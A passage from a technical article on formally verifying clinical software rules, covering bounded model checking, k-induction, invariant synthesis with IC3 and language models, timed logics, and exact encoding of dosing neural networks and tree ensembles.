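(assert (or (bad s0) (bad s1) (bad s2)
            (bad s3) (bad s4) (bad s5)))
(check-sat)
(get-value (e1 e2 e3 e4 e5))
```

The code does not fix the events, so the solver is free to choose them. It answers "sat" and returns one "document" followed by four "routine" visits:

| State | Event | open | count | owed | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
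| s₀ | (start) | false | 0 | false | no |
| s₁ | document | true | 0 | true | no |
| s₂ | routine | true | 1 | true | no |
| s₃ | routine | true | 2 | true | no |
| s₄ | routine | true | 3 | true | no |
| s₅ | routine | false | 4 | true | yes |

Without e5 and s5, the query covers up to four events and returns "unsat". Only the clean-up can close a need that is still owed, and it requires a count of four. Each routine visit adds at most one to the count, and documenting the need takes a visit of its own, so a violation needs at least five events. Of the 243 possible sequences of five events, only this one breaks the rule. With a longer waiting period, violations would make up a far smaller share of the sequences, which makes such faults hard to find by random testing.

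Without the clean-up step, the solver returns "unsat" at every bound tried. These results do not cover courses of care longer than those bounds, and covering them requires k-induction.

Developers do not always have to write the transition relation by hand. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) lists tools that build the formula from source code, including CBMC for C, JBMC for Java and Kani for Rust. A developer can add a clinical rule to the program as an assertion, and the tool searches all executions up to a bound for one that violates it.

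### Bookkeeping variables

The variable "owed" is an addition to the software's own variables, needed because Bad can refer to only one state while the rule concerns the past. "Open" is false whether someone resolved the need, which is fine, or the clean-up removed it, which is wrong. "Count" happens to differ between these cases in this example, but the check should not depend on a counter that belongs to the faulty software.

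The values of "owed" follow from the temporal formula. The need is owed if nobody has resolved it since a clinician documented it, which is a "since" formula, and both past operators can be computed step by step:

| Formula | When it is true after the latest event |
|---|---|
| once A | A is true now, or "once A" was already true |
| A since B | B is true now, or A is true now and "A since B" was already true |

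One yes/no variable per operator is therefore enough, however long the trace. For "read the allergy record before prescribing", the variable becomes true when someone reads the record, and Bad means that the software prescribes while the variable is false. Biere and colleagues note in their 2003 survey that most safety properties used in practice can be checked one state at a time once the model includes a small automaton that follows the trace. Here that automaton is "owed", which has two states.

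The modeller can make two mistakes with such a variable. If the software's own rules use "owed", the model behaves differently from the real program, which has no such variable. And if "owed" is set to false whenever the entry is closed, even by the clean-up step, Bad can never become true. The solver then reports no violation at any bound, which looks exactly like a successful verification.

### A deadline of six hours

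Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen, and a high result often calls for a second test. To encode "repeat lactate within six hours", each state needs a time stamp in minutes, "now", and a timer. "Pending" means that a repeat test is due, "start" is the time of the high result, and "late" records a missed deadline. After an event e, the new values (with a prime) are

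```
now'     >= now
late'    =  late or (pending and now' - start > 360)
pending' =  (e is a high result) or (pending and e is not a repeat test)
start'   =  now' if e is a high result and pending is false, else start
```

Bad is true exactly when "late" is true. The formula for late′ uses the old value of "pending" because a test after seven hours sets the new value to false, so a formula that used the new value would not detect that the test was late. The sign ">" allows a test at exactly six hours. The model also needs an event in which only time passes, because otherwise the deadline could never pass without a clinical event.

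A second high result while a test is pending does not restart the timer. If it did, a high result every five hours would postpone the deadline forever. One timer is enough here because a single repeat test satisfies the rule for all outstanding results, and the oldest has the earliest deadline. One timer is no longer enough when the window opens some time after the event that triggers it. For example, if a patient's blood pressure must fall one to three hours after each tablet, a fall 90 minutes after the first tablet and 30 minutes after the second satisfies the rule only for the first. Each tablet still awaiting a fall in blood pressure therefore needs its own timer.

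If the model allows any event at any time, the solver will return a trace in which nobody repeats the test, so the model must include whatever is supposed to trigger the test. Suppose that the software runs a job at every even hour and orders a test for each patient whose high result is at least five hours old, and that a nurse takes the blood at once. If the model counts time in whole hours, every test happens after five or six hours and the rule holds, but the rule fails if the model counts minutes. At 06:00, a result from 01:01 is only 4 hours and 59 minutes old, so the job does not order a test. The next job runs at 08:00, almost an hour too late. Lowering the age from five hours to four fixes the fault.

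A solver can decide such questions about times by adding inequalities. Let h be the time of the high result, c the last job that did not order a test and d the next job. In whole minutes, a violation of the repaired rule requires

c − h ≤ 239,  d − c ≤ 120,  h − d ≤ −361.

The left side cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so there is no violation. With the original limit of five hours, the first number is 299, the sum is 0 ≤ 58, and the solver can find times that satisfy all the constraints. These constraints belong to difference logic, which SMT-LIB defines as comparing two variables or comparing their difference with a constant (definition reproduced in Docs.rs' *smtlib 0.3.0*). Solvers treat each inequality as an arrow of a given length between two points. The constraints contradict each other exactly when some loop of arrows has a negative total length, and standard shortest-path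 algorithms can find such a loop.

### Steps, time stamps and real numbers

The faulty job shows that a model with coarse time can miss a violation. Finer steps are expensive if each one is a copy of the transition relation:

| Representation of time | Copies of T for a six-hour wait | What the model can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One step per hour | 6 | Faults that depend on minutes |
| One step per minute | 360 | Faults that depend on seconds |
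| One step per event, time stamps in whole minutes | One per event | Faults that depend on seconds |
| One step per event, real-valued time stamps | One per event | No fault because of rounding |

Time stamps in whole minutes are probably best for most clinical rules. Clinical records rarely have finer times, and a counterexample with a result at 01:01 is easier to discuss than one with two events a millionth of a second apart.

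Feng and colleagues do without steps altogether. In their encoding, every event is an object with a time and a flag that records whether it occurs in the trace. A rule that B must follow A after 5 to 10 time units becomes

for every event a of type A, there is an event b of type B with a.time + 5 ≤ b.time ≤ a.time + 10.

The bound then limits the number of events, not the time between them, so checking a trace over ten years need not take more computation than checking one over ten minutes. Their tests included a system for monitoring COVID patients at home, with 45 requirements. For one property, the solver found no violation within ten events, but with a limit of 100 events and wider data ranges, it found one with 16 events. An "unsat" result under a low bound can therefore be weak evidence that a property holds.

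Real-valued time causes difficulties mainly when traces can be endless. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) notes that satisfiability is then undecidable for full metric temporal logic, the standard extension of temporal logic with time windows. Metric interval temporal logic avoids this by forbidding single-instant windows, such as "exactly six hours later". A solver can translate its formulas into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

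A search over endless traces must also exclude those in which infinitely many events happen before the deadline, so that the deadline never arrives. With a six-hour deadline, events could occur after 3 hours, 4.5 hours, 5.25 hours and so on, each halving the time left. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2026) excludes such traces by considering only those whose time stamps grow without limit. Bounded model checking of safety rules avoids both difficulties because it considers only finitely many events.

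### What makes the formula grow

According to the 2003 survey, the unrolled formula grows roughly in proportion to the bound, the size of the rule and the size of the software's description. The tracker with k visits needs 4k + 3 variables, or 23 for five visits and 403 for a hundred. The number of possible sequences of events grows much faster, to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred visits. A solver does not check them one by one, but its running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

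Adding variables to each state has a similar effect. Tracking ten social needs instead of one makes the description about ten times as long. But if the count runs from 0 to 4, one need has 20 combinations of "open", "count" and "owed", while ten needs have 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

The software's behaviour may itself require a large bound. If the clean-up waited for 180 routine visits, no query with fewer than 181 events could find the fault. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) gives a more extreme example, a simple binary counter. The number of unrollings needed before the formula covers everything the counter can do is exponential in its number of digits.

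In practice, one starts with a low bound and raises it step by step. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues adapted their encodings to solvers that reuse much of their work from one bound to the next. For the tracker, the query with four events establishes that none of the first five states is bad, so the query with five events only has to check the sixth. This order also tends to produce the shortest counterexample, which is easier for a person to follow. Other methods can take longer when they are required to find the shortest one. For one property of the COVID system, Feng and colleagues found a violation in under six seconds, while a search that guaranteed the shortest took about 20 minutes, even though the first violation was already as short as possible.

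The kind of arithmetic matters as well. The developers' notes on arithmetic in the solver Z3 give these costs for a list of constraints that must all hold:

| Constraints | Clinical example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Differences compared with a constant | A deadline | Polynomial, by shortest paths |
| Linear, over real numbers | The total volume of several infusions | Polynomial |
| Linear, over whole numbers | Whole tablets that add up to a dose | NP-complete |
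| Products of whole-number variables | Number of tablets times strength, when both vary | Undecidable |

Clinical rules also contain "or" and "if", which make the problem in every row at least NP-hard. The difficulty in the last row can be avoided by limiting each variable, which leaves only finitely many cases, or by fixing the tablet strength, which makes the product linear. The Waymark benchmark uses the first method, bounding all its whole numbers. Its creators expect that real-valued doses and time intervals would enlarge the set of states but keep the questions decidable, given suitable theories.

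### Solvers for signals and timed events

Specialised solvers accept formulas with time windows directly. *STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) presents one for signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change over time, such as blood pressure. In its version of the logic, values are real numbers and time advances in whole steps. Like VERIMED, the tool checks requirements rather than software. It can find requirements that contradict each other or are redundant.

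Their example is a controller for irrigating a field. From any time up to 100, the flow must reach at least 50 litres a minute at some point between 10 and 40 time units later. But once it reaches 50, it must drop below 5 within 10 units and stay there for another 30. The tool finds in under a second that these requirements contradict each other. The low period and the window from 10 to 40 each cover 31 time points. If we count from 10 units before the flow drops, the window falls entirely within the low period, so the flow can't reach 50 in time. A low period one unit shorter would remove the contradiction. An infusion pump with a minimum dose and an enforced pause could have the same fault, and someone reading its requirements would be unlikely to spot it.

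The tool can run three methods in parallel:

- The first translates the formula for an SMT solver, with a separate variable for each signal at each time step up to the horizon, the last step that the formula can refer to.
- The second treats each signal as a function of time and leaves phrases such as "for every time t" in the formula, so the formula does not grow with the horizon.
- The third, a tableau, builds a tree of the possible ways to satisfy the formula and jumps over stretches of time in which nothing relevant changes.

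No method was best on every example. On a set of 37 requirements with a horizon of 13,799 steps, the first method timed out after two minutes, while the second took 0.02 seconds. On 31 aerospace requirements with a horizon of 1,010, the first took 38 seconds and the other two timed out. The second also failed on the irrigation example, which the first solved in 0.03 seconds. A hospital that tries only one encoding could easily conclude that its rules are too hard to check.

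Skipping time steps can also make a solver give wrong answers. The tableau improves on an earlier one from *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025). Zamponi and colleagues, who include two of the earlier tableau's creators, found that it could jump over a conflict. In their example, a condition p had to be both true and false at time 5. The earlier tableau jumped from time 3 to time 5, moved the requirement for p to time 7, and declared the formula satisfiable. In a search for violations, that would be a false alarm. They show that the flaw can also make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable, which would mean a missed violation. They proved the new rule correct by hand and formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

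*TEMPORA* (2025) presents a solver for metric interval temporal logic with past operators, where events have real-valued time stamps. The solver translates a formula into a timed automaton and searches for a path that satisfies the formula. On one test formula, the search took less than two milliseconds. To verify software with such a solver, one still has to describe the software as a formula or another automaton that the solver accepts.

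## Proving a rule for courses of care of any length

A bounded search checks a rule only up to a fixed number of visits, so it can miss a violation at the next visit. Many clinical rules have no natural last visit at which to stop searching. A social need can remain unresolved for decades, and Vancomycert's limit on the drug level has to hold for any number of doses.

### When a bound is enough

If a model has finitely many states, checking traces up to some fixed length is enough to cover every state it can reach. Each reachable state has a shortest trace leading to it, and Biere and colleagues call the length of the longest of these shortest traces the reachability diameter. If no trace up to that length contains a bad state, the model cannot reach one. The tracker with the four-visit clean-up can reach only six states, and the farthest takes five events to reach, so a bound of five was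 enough.

For a small model, a program can list every reachable state. It starts with the initial states, adds every state that one more event can produce, and stops when it finds no new ones. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* used this kind of search to check its verifier on the longitudinal test cases.

Larger models have too many states to list, and computing their diameter with a solver is difficult. The query must express that every state reachable in i + 1 events is also reachable in fewer, which goes beyond plain satisfiability. A solver can more easily look for the longest trace that never repeats a state. The length of that trace, the recurrence diameter, is always a safe bound but may be far too large. For example, if a form has ten tick boxes and one changes at each visit, any combination is at most ten visits away, but a trace can pass through all 1,024 combinations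 without repeating one, which takes 1,023 visits. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) concludes that there is no practical way to compute this number or bound it tightly.

Clarke, Kroening and colleagues point out in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that finding the smallest sufficient bound is at least as hard as verifying the rule, because that bound is zero if the rule holds and otherwise equals the length of the shortest counterexample.

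For some models, no such bound is sufficient. Without the faulty clean-up, the tracker's "count" rises at every routine visit while the need is open, so the tracker has infinitely many states. Induction can still prove the rule, which clearly holds because nothing is left that could close an unresolved need.

### Induction in one step

Ordinary induction takes two queries, in which ¬ means "not":

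- **Base:** Init(s₀) ∧ Bad(s₀)
- **Step:** ¬Bad(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ Bad(s₁)

The base query looks for a starting state that breaks the rule. The step query looks for an event that leads from a state that satisfies the rule to one that breaks it. If both are unsatisfiable, every starting state satisfies the rule and every event preserves it, so the rule holds after any number of events.

The rule for the tracker without the clean-up is "owed implies open". Nothing is owed at the start. Documenting a need sets "open" to true, resolving it sets "owed" to false, and a routine visit changes neither. Both queries return "unsat", so the rule holds after any number of visits.

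The step query does not contain Init, so its s₀ can be any good state, including one the software can never reach. Two copies of the state are therefore enough to cover traces of any length, but the step can also fail for a rule that is true.

### A true rule that plain induction cannot prove

Suppose a redesigned tracker keeps a resolved need on the screen until the next routine visit. A new variable, "confirmed", marks the entry as ready to close. All three variables start as false.

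| Event | open | owed | confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| document | becomes true | becomes true | becomes false |
| resolve | unchanged | becomes false | becomes true |
| routine | becomes false if "confirmed" is true | unchanged | unchanged |

The rule is still "owed implies open". The base query returns "unsat", because nothing is owed at the start. The step query is

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
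(set-logic ALL)
(declare-datatypes ((Event 0)) (((document) (resolve) (routine))))
(declare-datatypes ((State 0))
  (((st (open Bool) (owed Bool) (confirmed Bool)))))

(define-fun next ((s State) (e Event)) State
  (ite (= e document) (st true true false)
  (ite (= e resolve)  (st (open s) false true)
  (st (and (open s) (not (confirmed s))) (owed s) (confirmed s)))))

(define-fun bad ((s State)) Bool (and (owed s) (not (open s))))

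(declare-const s0 State)
(declare-const e1 Event)
(assert (not (bad s0)))
(assert (bad (next s0 e1)))
(check-sat)
(get-value (s0 e1))
```

The solver returns "sat" and gives a state in which all three variables are true, followed by a routine visit. The visit closes the entry because "confirmed" is true, even though the need is still owed.

The tracker can never be in that state, because it does not start there and no event leads there. Documenting a need makes "confirmed" false, and resolving one makes "owed" false. A routine visit that starts with "confirmed" true ends with "open" false. The solver has found a counterexample to induction, not to the rule. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a rule is true, every counterexample to its induction step must start from an unreachable state. If the state were reachable, the software could get there and then break the rule.

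### Looking back k states

One remedy is to require a longer run of good states before the bad one. This is k-induction, and ordinary induction is the case k = 1:

- **Base:** Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ₋₁))
- **Step:** ¬Bad(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬Bad(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

The base query is bounded model checking with k − 1 events. If both the base query and the step query are unsatisfiable, no trace breaks the rule. If a trace did break it, at least k states would come before its first bad state, because the base query is unsatisfiable, and all of them would be good. The last k of these, followed by the bad state, would then satisfy the step query, which contradicts the assumption that it is unsatisfiable.

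For the redesigned tracker, k = 2 is enough. The base query finds no bad state at the start or after one event. The step query looks for a good state s₀ that leads to a good state s₁, which then leads to a bad state s₂. The only good state that can lead to a bad one has all three variables true, so s₁ must be that state. No event leads to it, so no state can serve as s₀. The solver therefore returns "unsat", and the rule holds for courses of care of any length.

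Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, found that most of their hardware examples needed only a small k. But a harmless addition to a model can make the proof fail for every k. If the tracker also records cancelled visits, which don't change its state, the impossible state has itself as a predecessor. However large k is, the solver can then return k copies of that state followed by a routine visit.

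Sheeran and colleagues avoid this by requiring all states in the step query to differ. The requirement hides no violations, because cutting the loops out of a trace that reaches a bad state leaves a shorter trace that also reaches it. With it, k-induction decides every safety rule on a finite model, given enough time and memory. The number of pairs of states to compare grows with the square of k, to about 5,000 for k = 100.

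Requiring all states in a run to be different is of little use for rules with deadlines. The states then include a time stamp, so if the clock advances with each cancelled visit, no two states are the same and the solver can again return a run of any length.

A larger k also fails when a rule applies only at certain moments. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) describes a program with a check that comes after a loop, which can run any number of times. Many rounds without a failed check don't show what will happen in the next round, because the program may not have reached the check yet. Similarly, if a rule requires two medication lists to agree only at discharge, a hundred earlier days in hospital without a violation don't show whether the lists agree.

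### Adding an invariant

The other remedy is to state why the troublesome state is impossible. An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state. For the redesigned tracker, a useful one is

owed → not confirmed.

The solver can prove this invariant in one step because documenting a need makes "confirmed" false, resolving it makes "owed" false, and a routine visit changes neither variable. Adding the invariant to the original rule gives "owed implies open and not confirmed", which also passes both queries at k = 1. The impossible state no longer counts as good, so the step query cannot start from it. The proof still works with cancelled visits and time stamps, since neither affects the three variables. For the medication lists, the missing invariant is that the lists agree every day.

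An invariant has to be strong enough to exclude the state that caused the failure. *Quokka* (2025), a study of invariants written by language models, notes that correct invariants are easy to produce because any statement that is always true qualifies. For example, "count is never negative" is true of the first tracker but would be of little use in a proof.

### Telling a failed step from a real violation

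Suppose a programmer forgets to make "document" reset "confirmed". At k = 1, the base query still returns "unsat", and the step query returns the same answer as before, with all three variables true and then a routine visit. This time, however, the software can actually break the rule. A patient's housing need is resolved, which sets "confirmed" to true. The patient later loses the housing and a clinician documents a new need, but "confirmed" stays true, so the next routine visit closes the new entry. Bounded model checking finds this violation with three events: resolve, document, routine.

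The step query alone therefore cannot distinguish the correct tracker from the faulty one. What matters is whether the trace begins in a starting state:

| Base query | Step query | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Any answer | The rule is broken, and the trace shows how |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The rule holds for traces of any length |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Undecided, with no violation in the first k states |

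If either query returns "unknown" and the base query has found no violation, the result is also undecided.

When the step fails, a bounded search can check whether the first state of the solver's run is reachable, using a description of that state in place of Bad. In the faulty tracker, two events reach it, and the routine visit that follows breaks the rule. In the correct tracker, the search finds nothing at any bound. Finding nothing up to a given bound does not prove that the state is unreachable, but it is a good reason to look for an invariant that excludes it or to try a larger k. Until one of these succeeds, the verifier should abstain, as it should when a proof attempt runs out of time.

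If someone tells the solver to assume the invariant "owed implies not confirmed" without proving it, the faulty tracker passes at k = 1, because the assumption rules out the state that causes the harm.

### Letting a program find the invariant

IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), builds an invariant automatically. It keeps a series of formulas called frames. Frame 0 describes the starting states, and frame i includes every state reachable within i events, and usually some others. When a state in the last frame can lead to a violation, IC3 uses the solver to look for a predecessor in the frame before, then for a predecessor of that one, and so on. If the search reaches a starting state, the rule is broken. If a state has no such predecessor, IC3 adds a statement, or lemma, that excludes it and as many similar states as possible. Once two neighbouring frames are equivalent,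 they form an invariant that proves the rule.

For the redesigned tracker, IC3 would find the state with all three variables true, find no predecessor, and try to exclude a larger group of states. It could drop "open" from the description and learn "never both owed and confirmed", which is the invariant above. It could instead drop "owed" and learn "never both open and confirmed". That constraint holds after one event but fails after two, when a clinician documents a need and then resolves it, so IC3 would have to learn a different constraint later.

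This choice largely determines how fast IC3 works. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two copies of a circuit that should always finish together. A conventional version of IC3 learned a fact about a single bit that was true for only one step. A language model given the circuit's source code proposed that both copies are always in the same state, which helps to prove the rule for any number of steps. With such proposals, the system solved 10 of 14 hardware problems within an hour, including four that none of the three conventional or learning-based checkers in the comparison could solve.

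A solver checks each of the language model's proposals, so the model's mistakes do not make these proofs unsound. Anyone can check a finished invariant the same way, by confirming that it holds at the start, that every event preserves it, and that it implies the rule.

IC3 is the leading method for verifying hardware. *SecIC3* (2026) reports that rIC3, a checker built on IC3, won both the bit-level and word-level tracks of the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition. Even so, Su and colleagues report that 46 problems in that competition were not solved by any entrant.

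Simple invariants computed by a solver have brought smaller gains. In *A Fresh Look at Best Inductive Loop Invariant Synthesis for Bit-Vector Relations* (2026), k-induction alone proved 125 of 195 benchmark problems within 30 seconds each. Adding the best possible ranges for the variables made proofs 4 to 19 per cent faster and let them succeed at a smaller k. A range limits one variable at a time, so it cannot express that "owed" and "confirmed" are never true together.

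Language models can propose such relationships. Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, had six models suggest lemmas for 109 hardware tasks and checked them by one-step induction. With feedback over several rounds, at least one model succeeded on 98 tasks, and the best single model, Claude 4.7 Opus, succeeded on 94. The success rate was 84 per cent after excluding the tasks used as worked examples in the prompts and variants of those tasks.

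The comparison with conventional tools is more mixed. On 31 tasks that at least one of three leading tools could not prove within ten minutes, the language models proved 27 within an hour and rIC3 proved 13. But rIC3 took hundredths of a second on some tasks that took the language models minutes, and all three tools had failed on only one of the 27. Rules that span several moments were a weak point. Two of the three tasks whose rule covered three or more consecutive steps remained unsolved.

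Long traces caused trouble for CIll as well. Su and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.2 to find invariants for 76 checks on three processors that conventional tools had not solved in five hours. It found proofs for all 43 checks on two of the processors, one of them only after the time limit, with multiplication and division replaced by simpler operations. It proved none of the 33 on the third, where one instruction can take dozens of steps. Bounded model checking normally catches false invariants early, but here the shortest counterexample could be almost 100 steps long, so it missed some. A clinical rule that takes a hundred visits to violate would probably create the same problem.

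Most clinical rule layers are far simpler than a processor, and a developer who knows why the software keeps a need open can often write the invariant in one line. Rules with real-valued clocks may need another method. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) show how to prove that no sequence of timed actions, of any length, can reach a given goal. They translate the problem into timed automata, run a fast model checker, and check its result with a second program. They proved the translation correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and others had already used Isabelle/HOL to verify the checking program, so the fast model checker does not have to be trusted. If the goal were "six hours have passed without a repeat test", the same method would prove that the software never misses the deadline, provided that every numerical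 variable other than the clocks stays within a finite range.

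## Verifying rules when a learned model chooses the treatment

In the follow-up tracker, every change of state came from a rule that a person could read. When a learned model chooses the dose, the next state also depends on thousands of numbers that came out of training. The formula for the solver has to represent the model somehow, and developers have three ways to do it:

| What the formula contains | What a proof guarantees | Main cost |
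|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model, which may give any output | The rule holds with any model, even a retrained or malicious one | The rule layer must be strict enough to enforce the rule alone |
| The model's exact calculations | The rule holds with this model, for a stated range of inputs | The solver may never finish, and each retraining needs a new proof |
| A simpler stand-in for the model | The rule holds for the stand-in | The result carries over only as far as the stand-in matches the model |

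### Allowing the model any output

The cheapest method treats the model's output as a free variable, like the events in the tracker. Suppose that a rule layer caps each proposed dose at 500 mg, and that the patient must receive between 0 and 500 mg:

```
(declare-const proposed Real)
(define-fun given () Real
  (ite (> proposed 500.0) 500.0 proposed))
(assert (or (< given 0.0) (> given 500.0)))
(check-sat)
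```

The solver returns "sat" with a negative dose, such as −1 mg, because the cap sets no lower limit. If the rule layer also raises negative proposals to zero, the answer becomes "unsat", and the rule holds for every number that any model could propose. In running software, however, a failed calculation often produces the special value "not a number". The test "greater than 500" is false for this value, so the cap would let it through. The query above cannot reveal this fault because it uses the type Real, which has no such value.

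The formula does not mention the model and allows any model output, so the proof still holds after retraining. But the solver may return, as a counterexample, a dose that the actual model would never propose, and the only remedy is a stricter rule layer. Some rules cannot be proved this way. For example, if the software must raise an alarm when a patient deteriorates, the model may fail to output one, so the rule layer has to detect the deterioration itself.

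*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to insulin delivery. Its phone app reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and sets the rate of an insulin pump. A neural network anticipates meals, while a simple formula reacts only to measured glucose and the insulin already given. The app compares how much insulin each would have delivered over the past three hours and lets the network exceed the formula by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating.

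To test this limit, Venugopalan and colleagues multiplied the network's doses by ten in a simulator with 21 virtual patients. Without the limit, the average time in the healthy glucose range fell from 88 per cent to zero. With it, the figure was 78 per cent. The limit also constrains a network that works properly:

| Time in healthy range | Formula alone | Network alone | Network with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
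| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

For adolescents, the limit removed nearly all of the network's advantage.

These figures come from simulation. The formal proof covers the software's key functions, which the team rewrote in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier relies on an SMT solver. The team found nine bugs in the process, none of them in the core dosing algorithms. Several involved user settings that interacted with those algorithms in unexpected ways. To allow for sensor error, the proof includes the patient's true glucose level as a variable that exists only in the proof, much like "owed" in the tracker, and assumes that the sensor's readings stay within the manufacturer's error bounds. Only one person had used the full system to deliver insulin. In the week the team reports, the app followed the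 formula instead of the network 27 per cent of the time.

### Encoding a neural network exactly

A network's calculations are simple enough to write as a formula. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In SMT-LIB, this output is written as "(ite (> sum 0.0) sum 0.0)", with one line for each unit.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Once it is fixed which units are "on", the network reduces to a linear function and the solver has only linear inequalities to handle. But a network with 192 hidden units has 2¹⁹² such patterns, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Specialised solvers such as Marabou avoid most of them by first working out which units are always on or always off for the permitted inputs, then splitting into cases only for the rest.

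The size of network these tools can handle depends heavily on the property being verified. *Vancomycert* cites a figure of 68 million nodes for Marabou. But the benchmarks behind such figures mostly test small changes to a single input, which settles the state of many units in advance, whereas a clinical rule has to cover a whole population of patients. An annual competition compares the tools on standard hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the most recent one, held in Lisbon, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

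Most of these tools also treat the network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. Verifying the code with rounding included is much harder. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general software verifiers solved less than a tenth of the benchmark problems that contained a whole network, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were about the largest they could handle.

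### Tree ensembles

Many clinical risk scores come from tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of decision trees. Each branch of a tree tests whether one measurement is below a threshold, so these models suit a solver well. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trees and two measurements, where the thresholds are 3 and 4 for the first measurement and 2 and 3 for the second. Each measurement therefore falls into one of three ranges, and nine combinations cover every possible input.

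The encoding needs one yes/no variable per threshold, along with constraints such as "below 3 implies below 4". It is exact, because the ensemble gives the same output for all inputs in the same combination of ranges. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of thresholds, and a hundred trees of depth six can contain up to 6,300 tests.

Naik and colleagues study whether a prediction can change a lot when only certain protected features, such as sex or age, change. Like the missing-value rule, this check requires two copies of one patient, and earlier work showed that the problem is NP-hard. Their tool estimates how many combinations of ranges are affected, within a chosen error, because a single counterexample does not show how widespread a fault is. They tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees. The count weights every combination equally, including those that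 match no real patient, so it does not measure how many patients the fault would affect.

Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, translated tree ensembles into Boolean formulas and checked rules of the form "outside these ranges, the model must give this answer". In an intensive-care example, adjusting the score at which the model raises an alarm was enough to satisfy the rule, and the verifier could find the threshold that did so with the fewest false alarms. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports running times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, which depend largely on the dataset and grow exponentially with the size of the model.

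### Why exact encoding does not reach large language models

Large language models use transformers, networks in which every word of a text can influence how the model processes every other word. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and return one output. They ask whether any text leads to a given output, which a solver must determine to find a violation. No algorithm can always decide this for transformers with unlimited text length and exact arithmetic.

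Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. But Sälzer and colleagues show that it is then NEXPTIME-hard, which means it is provably harder than any NP-complete problem. Limiting the length of the text also makes the question decidable, but it is still at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. These are worst-case results, so a particular model might be easier to verify.

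Checking texts one by one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of just 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a proof is feasible only if logic can describe the set of inputs compactly. For a dosing network, two inequalities describe "weight from 50 to 100 kg". But nobody has a formula for "all notes in which the patient mentions chest pain", so the query could not even be written down.

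*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes exact bounds for softmax, the step in which a transformer turns scores into weights, but it does not verify a whole language model. According to its survey, the guarantees available at that scale concern the software around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests, or the actions the model takes. If a language model helps choose a treatment, developers who want a proof must therefore mostly rely on the first method, which allows the model any output.

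### One safe dose

A dosing network can be small enough to encode exactly. The one in *Vancomycert* has five inputs: current drug concentration, body temperature, white-cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and about 9,000 parameters. Its single output is the next dose, and the patient receives a dose every 12 hours. The network learned from simulated treatment of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a hand-written rule set the doses.

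The patient model has three constants. The absorption rate kₐ describes how fast the drug enters the blood, the elimination rate kₑ how fast the body clears it, and V the volume through which it spreads. A dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

This rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. If p is the height of the peak for each milligram and c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose, the network must satisfy

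c + p · dose ≤ limit.

Take a patient with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, whose concentration is 12 mg/L and must stay at or below 20 mg/L. The peak comes after 2.56 hours. The two exponentials are then 0.7743 and 0.0774, so

p = 1 / (50 × 0.9) × (0.7743 − 0.0774) ≈ 0.0155 mg/L per mg.

The patient's concentration can rise by another 8 mg/L, so the dose can be at most 8/p, or about 516.6 mg. A dose of 516 mg satisfies the condition, while 517 mg slightly exceeds the limit.

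The condition is stricter than necessary because it adds the new peak to the full 12 mg/L, although the body clears some of that drug before the new dose peaks. If the earlier drug is fully absorbed, the concentration after 516 mg peaks at about 17.7 mg/L, and the same equations would allow about 670 mg. This simplification keeps the condition linear in the dose, as the network solver requires. An exact condition would be nonlinear because the time of the combined peak depends on the dose.

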